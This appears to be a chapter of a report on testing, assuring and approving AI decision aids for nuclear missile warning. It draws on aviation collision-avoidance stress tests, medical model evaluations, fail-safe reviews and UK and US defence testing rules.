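| Technique | Example for a missile-warning aid | What testers look for |
|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | Freeze one radar's readings or cut a communication line | One broken part that causes a wrong alert without anyone noticing |
| Overload | Send in tracks faster than the specified peak | Late alerts, or data that the system drops silently |
| False or conflicting data | Add a forged report, or a satellite detection that the radar contradicts | High confidence when the sources disagree |
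| Shifted inputs | Use a missile or weather that was absent from the training data | Errors on unfamiliar cases, with confidence scores as high as ever |
| Automated search | Let a program choose the faults, the weather and the timing | Combinations that no tester thought of |

Fault injection, such as changing one digit in NORAD's outgoing messages, would have exposed the weakness behind the 1980 alerts. Testers also need to record how a system fails. An aid handles the loss of a radar well if it displays a warning to the officer. If it keeps showing the last known position as though it were current, the officer has no reason to doubt it.

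Testers can try single faults by hand, but not every combination of faults. A system with 20 parts has 190 possible pairs of failed parts and 1,140 possible trios. If each failure can begin in any one of 60 seconds, testing every trio would take about 246 million tests.

### Searching for likely failures

Airliners carry a decision aid that watches for other aircraft and, about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, advises the pilot to climb, descend or level off. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X to replace the older version, TCAS. During that development, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used a program to search for near-collisions that ACAS X would not prevent (*Adaptive Stress Testing*, 2018). They defined a near-collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

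Some near-collisions are unavoidable, because a pilot can always swerve into another aircraft at the last moment. Lee and colleagues therefore searched for the most likely path to a failure.

The simulator put a copy of the ACAS X software in each aircraft. For every second of an encounter, it calculated what the sensors detected, what ACAS X advised, what the pilots did and where the aircraft went. The simulated pilots started to follow the first advice after five seconds and any later advice after three, and then obeyed it perfectly. When not following advice, they flew according to a statistical model based on radar data from all US airspace.

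The search program chose the pilots' own manoeuvres and learned to maximise its total score:

- For each second, it received ln *p*, where *p* measures how likely pilots are to make that manoeuvre in that situation.
- If the encounter ended without a near-collision, it lost *d* points, where *d* is the smallest distance between the aircraft.
- If the encounter ended in a near-collision, it received a fixed bonus and lost nothing for distance.

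The distance penalty guides the search, since a miss by 600 feet scores better than a miss by 6,000. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so likelier failures also score better. Suppose one near-collision requires a single manoeuvre that pilots make one time in 1,000, and another requires three manoeuvres, each of which they make one time in 20. The first scores ln 0.001 ≈ −6.9. The second has a probability of only 1 in 8,000 and scores lower, at 3 × ln 0.05 ≈ −9.0.

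The researchers couldn't see the internal workings of ACAS X, which the FAA had supplied as a finished program, so they had the search choose random seeds, numbers that determine the simulator's random choices. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so engineers can replay any failure exactly, which NORAD's engineers could not do after the 1979 alert.

The search builds a tree in which each branch is a seed for the next second. At each fork it usually follows the branch with the highest value of

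*Q* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*),

where *Q* is the branch's average score so far, *N* is the number of visits to the fork and *n* the number of times the search has tried that branch. The first term favours branches that have done well, and the second favours branches that the search has rarely tried. The constant *c* sets the balance between them. From time to time the search adds a new branch, and beyond the edge of the tree it picks seeds at random until the encounter ends.

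Lee and colleagues ran this search 2,000 times from each of 100 starting positions of two aircraft, and found a near-collision from 18 of those positions. In a comparison with equal computing time, ordinary random simulation found none. In one near-collision, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded. The pilot then climbed as advised, towards the other aircraft, which was now above.

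With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions from 25 of 100 starting positions. In some of these near-collisions, all three aircraft received the same instruction, so they kept closing in without gaining vertical separation. This happened because ACAS X coordinates advice between pairs of aircraft, and the messages within the three pairs can conflict. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

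The researchers picked starting positions that were likely to lead to a near-collision, and the search then steered towards one, so the 18% is not the risk of a near-collision in flight. In a separate set of about six million simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision in roughly 1 in 5,700.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and looked for near-collisions that only one of them would have prevented. Out of 2,700 starting positions, they found 10 from which only ACAS X failed and 22 from which only TCAS failed. Some of the ACAS X failures occurred because it is designed to give its advice later than TCAS, which spares pilots unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing fast.

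The researchers reported their findings to the developers, who had to weigh such rare failures against more frequent alerts. They couldn't judge that tradeoff from a list of failures, but they could from large random simulations, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17% to 54% and roughly halved the number of alerts. In September 2018 the aviation standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the replacement for TCAS.

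### Why aviation is easier

The physics of flight is well understood, so a simulator can calculate where an aircraft will be five seconds after its pilot pulls up. Radar has recorded huge numbers of ordinary flights, so the search has a sound basis for *p*. Everyone also agrees that a near-collision is a failure.

An aid that advises on a blockade has none of these advantages. A designer could ask experts how likely a government is to mobilise after a false radar report, but nobody has been able to check these experts' forecasts, so the search would find only the failure they consider most likely. The search would also need to replace *d* with some measure of how close a crisis came to war.

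Likelihood is also the wrong measure when an opponent chooses the inputs. An opponent could easily produce a pattern of jamming that might never occur by accident. For deliberate attacks, testers could replace *p* with an estimate of the resources the opponent would need, so that the search targets the way to deceive the aid that requires the fewest resources.

### Stress tests of medical aids

In 2025, Pias, Afrose and colleagues tested models that predict which hospital patients will die (*Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*). They made 177,507 altered versions of the records of a few surviving patients with healthy readings, for example by giving them dangerously low blood pressure. They made 12 of these versions with an automated search that changed the readings step by step in the direction that most increased a model's error.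 The models failed to recognise 66% of the injuries in the tests. When a single vital sign was critical, three of the models gave the right answer in only 22% to 38% of cases.

Some of these patients may be impossible, because a person whose breathing stays dangerously slow for 48 hours is unlikely to have normal readings for everything else. Doctors reviewed only 18 of the cases, and the researchers took the right answers for the rest from published ranges.

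Testers can find some of a model's errors without knowing the true risk. One model gave a 58% risk of death to a patient who scored 3 out of 6 for movement, and a 1% risk to an otherwise identical patient who scored 1, the worst possible. This is wrong because a worse score shouldn't lower the risk. Testers could check a warning aid the same way, since its estimate of the threat shouldn't fall when they add another hostile launch to the data.

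In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) gave seven language models 240 medical cases, first in tidy form and then with complications such as irrelevant detail, emotional language or contradictions. On a test of which problem was most urgent, five of the seven models got 39 of 40 tidy cases right, so they looked equally good. In another test, patients contradicted the medical evidence, for instance by denying that they drank when blood tests pointed to alcohol. GPT-5 then abandoned 27% of the judgements it had got right in the tidy version, and DeepSeek 6%. A version of the small model Qwen3-8B with extra medical training abandoned 50%, compared with 27% for the original. Developers have since replaced GPT-5, but the Qwen3-8B result suggests that specialist training does not necessarily make a model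 more robust.

As in the nuclear scenarios, a model can be consistent without being reliable. Shen and colleagues think they found an example in a compressed model that seldom changed its judgements but was poor at extracting information from untidy cases. The example is only partly convincing, because the model was stable on one task and weak on another. It had answered 39 of the 40 urgency questions correctly and changed only one of those answers under stress. A buyer would need to test information extraction separately.

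The most disputed recent result concerns ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 cases and collected 960 responses by varying details such as the patient's race and whether relatives played down the symptoms. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), the system advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the patient should have gone straight to hospital. But those 64 responses came from four cases covering two conditions, and a severe asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check on textbook emergencies such as strokes, the system made no such errors in 128 responses.

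The prompts told the system to choose one of four letters and not to ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same four emergency cases to six general models in different formats.

| Format | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer by letter | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message, free answer | 50% |
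| Rewritten as a patient's message, answer by letter | 21% |

The 50% is less alarming than it looks, because every one of those answers told the patient to get care the same day. The scale had no same-day option, so the scorers put them in the 24-to-48-hour category. In an earlier experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues with a similar asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right answer in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely.

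They did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so they haven't shown that its errors were an artefact. Its mishandling of the asthma case is a real failure in the format that Ramaswamy and colleagues used. But the 52% figure is a poor estimate of how often patients with emergencies get bad advice. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates of 2% to 17% in studies of such tools, though the tools, patients and definitions differed.

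### What a failed search can show

One reproducible failure proves that a system can fail, if the scenario could really happen. Before demanding a repair, engineers should ask people who know the setting whether it could, because a search is good at finding errors in the simulator as well as in the system. In some of the ACAS X near-collisions, a pilot suddenly dived towards another aircraft. Real pilots would be less likely to do that than the simulator assumed, because they get an earlier warning of nearby traffic, which the simulator left out.

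A search that finds no failures is much harder to interpret than one that finds some. When Lee and colleagues' search ended without a near-collision, they could not tell whether none was possible or the program had missed one. The rule of three doesn't help, because a search does not draw its trials at random from real use. Testers can measure how good a search is by planting known faults in a copy of the system. If the search finds 18 of 20, they have some reason to trust it on faults of that kind, but not on kinds nobody thought to plant.

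No search can find a hazard that the simulator leaves out. Lee and colleagues assumed perfect sensors and pilots who obeyed after a short delay, so their search could not have found a failure caused by radio interference or by a pilot who ignored the advice. In early March 2025, aircraft near Washington's Reagan airport received false collision warnings from TCAS. In a letter, House Transportation Committee Democrats (2025) counted ten instructions to manoeuvre and three abandoned landings. According to the letter, the FAA traced the interference to anti-drone equipment that the Secret Service was operating outside agreed limits. The Secret Service denied involvement, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*.

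The Soviet false alarm of 1983 illustrates the same limit. The positions of satellites and the sun are predictable, so testers using modern methods could search for the most likely combinations of sunlight and cloud that resemble a missile launch. But they would find them only if someone had thought to include reflections from clouds in the simulator.

### Fail-safe reviews of nuclear weapons

Fail-safe reviews help to list the hazards of nuclear weapons. Independent experts look for ways that a weapon could be used by accident, without authority or because of a false warning. Typical safeguards include physical switches that prevent detonation and a rule that no one person can launch a weapon, according to *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation that campaigns for these reviews. A US advisory committee completed a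 review in 1992. Congress ordered another in December 2021, which was finished in 2024. The second review's mandate covered warning systems and command and control as well as the weapons (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2022). A government can review its own arsenal without negotiating a treaty, and NTI has held workshops on how to do this with officials and experts from China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan.

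In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argued that AI may undermine three assumptions behind earlier fail-safe reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that people can adequately test the technology. It called for new reviews that account for AI, and for a better understanding of where AI is used and what weaknesses it brings. This would have to cover intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support as well as nuclear command.

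Such an inventory would be valuable because testers can't inject a fault into a tool they don't know about. But a review can't make an untestable aid testable. If the third assumption fails, reviewers may have to recommend not using the aid for certain decisions, or giving officers a way to check its advice.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative also wants reviewers to be independent, consult scientists and private companies, and make recommendations on spending as well as equipment and procedures. Spending matters because testing can require new equipment. NORAD, for example, requested a separate test computer but did not receive funding for it.

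### When a test reaches the live system

In the 1979 alert, test data reached live screens through a computer, but an officer at Hawaii's emergency management agency sent the false alert of 13 January 2018. The agency was running an internal missile drill at 8:07 a.m. when the alert went to phones and broadcasters across the state, telling people to take shelter from an incoming ballistic missile.

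The recorded message that started the drill contained the word "exercise" three times, but also the phrase "this is not a drill". The officer later wrote that he had heard only the latter phrase and believed the attack was real. Investigators from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could not interview him and, according to their report as quoted by Maui Now, could not fully judge whether his account was credible. He might have known it was a drill and sent the live alert by accident.

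Hawaii's emergency management agency took 13 minutes to tell the public on social media that its missile alert was false, according to Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, and 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system itself. An intercontinental missile can arrive in about 30 minutes. The FCC blamed human error and inadequate safeguards, and Hawaii's own investigators also blamed poor software design. The FCC later recommended that agencies stop using the phrase "this is not a drill" in drills, according to KCUR's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018).

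If the officer's account is true, the drill went wrong because it was realistic. Testers want people to react as they would in an emergency, but anyone who believes the emergency is real may act on it. Requiring a second person to approve every alert would help more against a slip of the hand than against a misunderstanding, because both people might have heard the same recording.

Testers can avoid much of the danger by running the aid on a separate copy of the system that has no connection to the real transmitters or command posts. But this leaves the real connections untested, and that is where NORAD's fault lay in June 1980, so testers have to use the live system at some point. Before they do, they should tell everyone who might receive the output, and practise cancelling a false alert until they can do it in far less than the 38 minutes Hawaii took in 2018.

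## From evidence to approval

Once the tests are over, somebody has to decide whether officers may use the aid. The file might contain scores from test launches, replays of old alerts, specialists' opinions, simulator runs and a list of failures from a stress test. Nobody can average these results, because they bear on different questions. An *assurance case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Whoever writes one starts from the decision and works back to what each result would have to show.

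### The parts of an assurance case

The format puts a claim at the top and its context next to it, meaning what the system is, who will use it and where. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) uses this format for an AI-based digital copy of UK airspace. Nobody can test the claim that a warning aid is safe in general, but testers can start testing a narrower claim, such as that it is safe for trained officers in one warning centre while both radars are working.

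*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) lists the other parts, which a simple example can illustrate:

- **Claim:** the aid recognises a certain type of missile.
- **Evidence:** it recognised all 40 test launches.
- **Argument:** a missile's engine gives off the same heat in a test as in a war.
- **Side claim:** the opponent has not changed the engine since the tests.
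- **Defeater**, a doubt that would undermine the case: all 40 launches took place under clear skies.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies rules that require the team making a safety case to deal with every defeater. The team could find recordings of launches through cloud, or limit the claim to clear skies. They could also ask the person approving the system to accept the doubt openly as a remaining risk. If the doubt is serious and they can neither remove nor reduce it, the case fails. The method does not set a limit on remaining doubt, so the people using it have to set one.

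### Arguing for a decision already made

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved. If a ministry has already signed the contract, they may look only for evidence that supports the purchase. Bloomfield and Rushby, who proposed a stricter form of the method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), accept that confirmation bias is a natural concern. They write that competent outside reviewers are a good defence but usually arrive when the case is nearly finished.

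One of their remedies is a *countercase*, an assurance case for the opposite claim. For a warning aid, a separate team would argue that the aid will cause an officer to misjudge a real track. Authors can also test each piece of evidence by asking how likely that evidence would be if the claim were false. By that test, a warning system's clean peacetime record is no evidence that it would detect an attack.

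Some methods measure confidence in an assurance case by counting how many doubts, or "defeaters", its writers have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score written as 18|20 when they have resolved 18 of 20. Writers can easily inflate this score. If they add 80 trivial doubts and resolve them all, it rises to 98|100, while the same two serious doubts remain open. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes recording how serious each doubt is, the assumptions behind it and the reason for dismissing it.

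These remedies make poor reasoning easier to find, but someone still has to look for it. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports that participants in discussions for ExamAI, a German project on auditing AI, found it hard to set objective criteria that would lead different auditors to the same verdict. A ministry could measure this problem by giving the same case to two separate teams of auditors. It should also have the countercase team report to someone who loses nothing if the project is cancelled.

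### Valid for a limited purpose

Planners often use models that would fail any strict test of validity. *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models* (Bigelow and Davis, 2003), a RAND study for the US Air Force, proposed giving these models a qualified label, such as "valid for exploratory analysis". In exploratory analysis, planners run a model over many combinations of uncertain assumptions to see which conclusions hold up.

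Suppose a planner varies the enemy's readiness, the weather and the length of warning in a model, and a blockade does better than an air strike in 950 of 1,000 combinations. The blockade's advantage in the model therefore does not depend on one guess about these conditions. But the planner cannot conclude that the blockade has a 95% chance of being better, because nobody knows how likely each combination is, and all 1,000 runs share any errors in the model.

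Bigelow and Davis also wanted analysts to explain a model's logic in real-world terms that experts can follow. Such an explanation is useful when it describes how the model works, but it is less useful with a language model, which can write a plausible explanation for almost any recommendation.

A label stating an aid's limits protects officers only if they see it. At West Point, the words "extensively tested" nearly doubled an adviser's influence on the cadets. A warning aid should therefore display the label beside its advice, stating, for example, that nobody has validated the aid for use with jammed sensors.

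### Two claims about a missile-warning aid

Suppose a warning centre buys an aid that ranks the tracks from its satellites and radars for a human officer. The developer could make the weak claim that the aid shows the officer relevant data sooner and never hides a track, or the strong claim that the officer can rely on the aid's stated probability of an attack.

Testers can check the weak claim in parts:

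| Part of the claim | Evidence needed | A doubt to deal with |
|---|---|---|
| Every incoming track stays on the screen | A simple separate program that compares incoming tracks with displayed ones, tested under overload and with injected faults | One failure might stop both programs |
| Officers find relevant data sooner | Timed simulator runs with and without the aid, as in TADMUS | The crews may have practised similar scenarios |
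| Officers still notice a missile that the aid ranks last | Simulator runs in which testers deliberately put the missile at the bottom | Crews may search the list more carefully in a test |

Without the last part, the claim could be true and still mislead. If a missile is 38th on a list of 40, an officer with two minutes may never reach it, even though the aid displays it. Suppose crews without the aid overlook the missile in 4% of runs, and crews whose aid ranks it last overlook it in 10%. In practice, the aid has then hidden the missile, and the developer has to change the display, perhaps by marking every track that nobody has examined.

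None of this evidence requires a real attack, because the testers insert the missile track themselves and know which one it is. They can't reproduce the fear of a real alert, so whoever approves the aid has to accept the risk that the test results won't hold in one. The officer keeps the complete list of tracks and can ignore the ranking, which limits the harm if they don't hold.

The strong claim needs different evidence. To check whether the aid's 70% estimates are accurate, testers would collect many occasions when it gave that figure and see whether an attack was under way in about 70% of them. They can't do this without real attacks.

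Simulated attacks can't supply the missing evidence, because the exercise designers decide how often those attacks happen. The probability also depends on the prior chance of an attack, which has to come from experts whose estimates nobody can check. This doubt is serious and the developer can't reduce it, so the case for the strong claim fails.

The developer could instead report how closely a track resembles a missile. Test launches and recorded false tracks provide the ground truth. Of 200 tracks that the aid scores at about 90%, roughly 180 should turn out to be missiles, provided the test contains the same mix of missiles and false tracks as real service. An officer could use this score, but the label on the screen should be "missile", because a missile may be on a test flight rather than part of an attack.

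### Ways to reduce what must be proved

A warning centre can run a new aid silently, feeding it live data and logging its output while the officers work as before. NORAD held about 3,700 routine conferences in the eighteen months to June 1980, or nearly 2,500 a year. If an aid ran silently for a year at that pace and never rated a harmless event as an attack, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1 in 800 on its false-alarm rate for such events, provided that the events were independent and representative. The log would not show whether the aid would miss an attack or how officers would react to its advice.

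The centre can also restrict the aid to recommending steps that people can reverse, such as checking a second radar or waking a commander. An unnecessary radar check might take a minute, so a ministry could accept more errors. If it accepts one bad prompt in 100, it needs about 300 trials without an error, compared with 30,000 if it accepts only one in 10,000. However, an opponent may not see a step as reversible. SAC's crews could switch their engines off again in June 1980, but a Soviet observer might have taken the activity for preparations to attack.

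An independent source of warning, such as raw sensor displays that bypass the aid, lets officers catch its mistakes. That benefit disappears if officers trust the aid and stop looking at the displays. The centre could require officers to record their own judgement before seeing the ranking. This would take time, so it may be practical only for routine events.

The conditions for withdrawing an aid should be written down before it enters service, because few people will want to argue about switching it off in the middle of an alert. For example, officers might have to stop using it after any change to a sensor's software, or if it ranks a test launch below tenth place. They also need regular practice without the aid so that they can still do the work if it is withdrawn.

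A log of near misses records the aid's errors that somebody caught. If simulator runs suggest that crews catch 90% of the aid's errors, 27 near misses in a year imply about three errors that nobody caught. Officers will report near misses honestly only if they don't expect punishment for them.

### British rules

Britain's main directive on military AI is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, version 1.1, November 2024). The ministry promised to review it at least every two years. Teams must rate the ethical risk of each use of AI, and the rating determines who approves it. The part of the ministry that runs the project can approve lower-risk uses, but the highest-risk uses need approval from one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, exceptionally, from ministers.

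The directive requires teams to define the conditions in which the AI may operate, monitor its performance, and take it out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds. When AI supports an important or risky decision, an expert should check its output. For some applications, assurance will be too difficult, and then "AI must not be adopted".

Two of the directive's provisions would work badly for nuclear warning. Teams base the rating on the risk that remains when safeguards are "in place and working as intended". A team could assume that the officer will catch the aid's errors, and so obtain a lower rating and a less senior approver, before anyone has tested whether officers do. The directive also allows a team to argue that an AI system is no riskier than the people or technology it replaces. This is a sensible standard for route planning, but for nuclear warning the comparison would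 require the error rate of officers facing a real nuclear attack, which nobody knows.

The directive has been difficult to put into practice. The ministry itself called it an "ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* reports that in June 2026 Cockburn and Farrow identified eight areas of difficulty, including how to judge whether evidence is adequate. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* notes that a system can test well and still fail six months into service, and that Britain has no separate procedure for buying AI. In October 2026, Cole and Wilkinson's *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* called for mandatory testing as the new government expanded its military AI partnerships with Ukraine and the United States.

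### American rules and the test office

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect on 9 December 2024 and covers operational testing, meaning testing in realistic conditions of use. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that developers never see. The set must include unfamiliar cases and allow for erroneous inputs. Testers must also evaluate the AI together with its human users and continue testing after it enters service.

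These are good rules, but the manual does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, including language models such as Claude, which Maven reportedly used. The department planned to extend it when test procedures for these technologies matured. General guidance on buying software leaves a similar gap. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) works through the purchase of an imaginary targeting AI and finds that the rules explicitly cover AI testing only when the buyers add separate guidance from the Pentagon's AI office.

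The manual was issued by the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which gives the Pentagon and Congress an independent view of the armed services' own tests. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office in May 2025 to cut its staff from 94 to 45. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites a news report of an 80% budget cut. Hegseth thought much of the office's work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons to the troops. Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety.

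*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June by GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. GAO also asked whether Congress needs to explicitly require oversight of programmes outside the major weapons purchases, including classified ones. A software aid for a warning centre could easily be one of these programmes.

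In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) adopted a strategy that lists testing and certification among possible "blockers" to remove. It created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law, presumably including much of the testing manual. The strategy also calls for the newest AI models to be in use within 30 days of public release. If testers treat each new model as a new system, they would need to run 1,000 clean, representative trials a day to reach 30,000 in that time. Running ten a day would give them 300, enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%.

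Congress has added some requirements. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 includes a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A proposed bill published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) would class any use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications as "high-consequence". In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to put stronger safeguards in the 2027 act.

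Existing law on AI in nuclear command contains little about evidence. Section 1638 of the 2025 defence act makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards or the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions, as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. The section's heading calls it a "Sense of Congress", a term for a non-binding opinion. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it allows AI in early warning. Like the pledges of human control, the policy statement sets no standard for the accuracy of the advice, so an aid that printed an unsupported attack probability could comply with it.

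### Does slow approval cost lives?

If an aid works, people may die while it waits for approval, such as a bleeding casualty whom a medic could have found sooner with its help. The Department of War's strategy argues more generally that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Critics reply that weak testing also kills people. The Office of Senator Warren (2025) said that the cuts to the test office would cost service members' lives, and Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the new strategy measures success by how fast the Pentagon adopts technology, not by how reliable the technology is.

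Which side is right depends largely on whether ordinary use would reveal a bad aid. Suppose an army treats 1,000 casualties each quarter, and a new triage aid has a 70% chance of saving 20 of them and a 30% chance of causing 30 extra deaths. The expected gain is five lives per quarter (0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30). The table compares three policies over two years, assuming that a three-month test would correctly show whether the aid saves lives.

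| Policy | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| Use the aid immediately and never discover whether it is harmful | 40 |
| Test it for three months, then use it only if it helps | 98 |
| Use it immediately and withdraw it after three months if it is harmful | 103 |

With these invented numbers, immediate use is slightly better if medics would discover the harm quickly, and much worse if they would not. The strategy relies on "continuous field experimentation", with feedback from users within days. That can work for logistics software and perhaps for everyday triage, if someone tracks what happens to the patients. But people could use a nuclear warning aid daily for thirty years without learning how it handles an attack.
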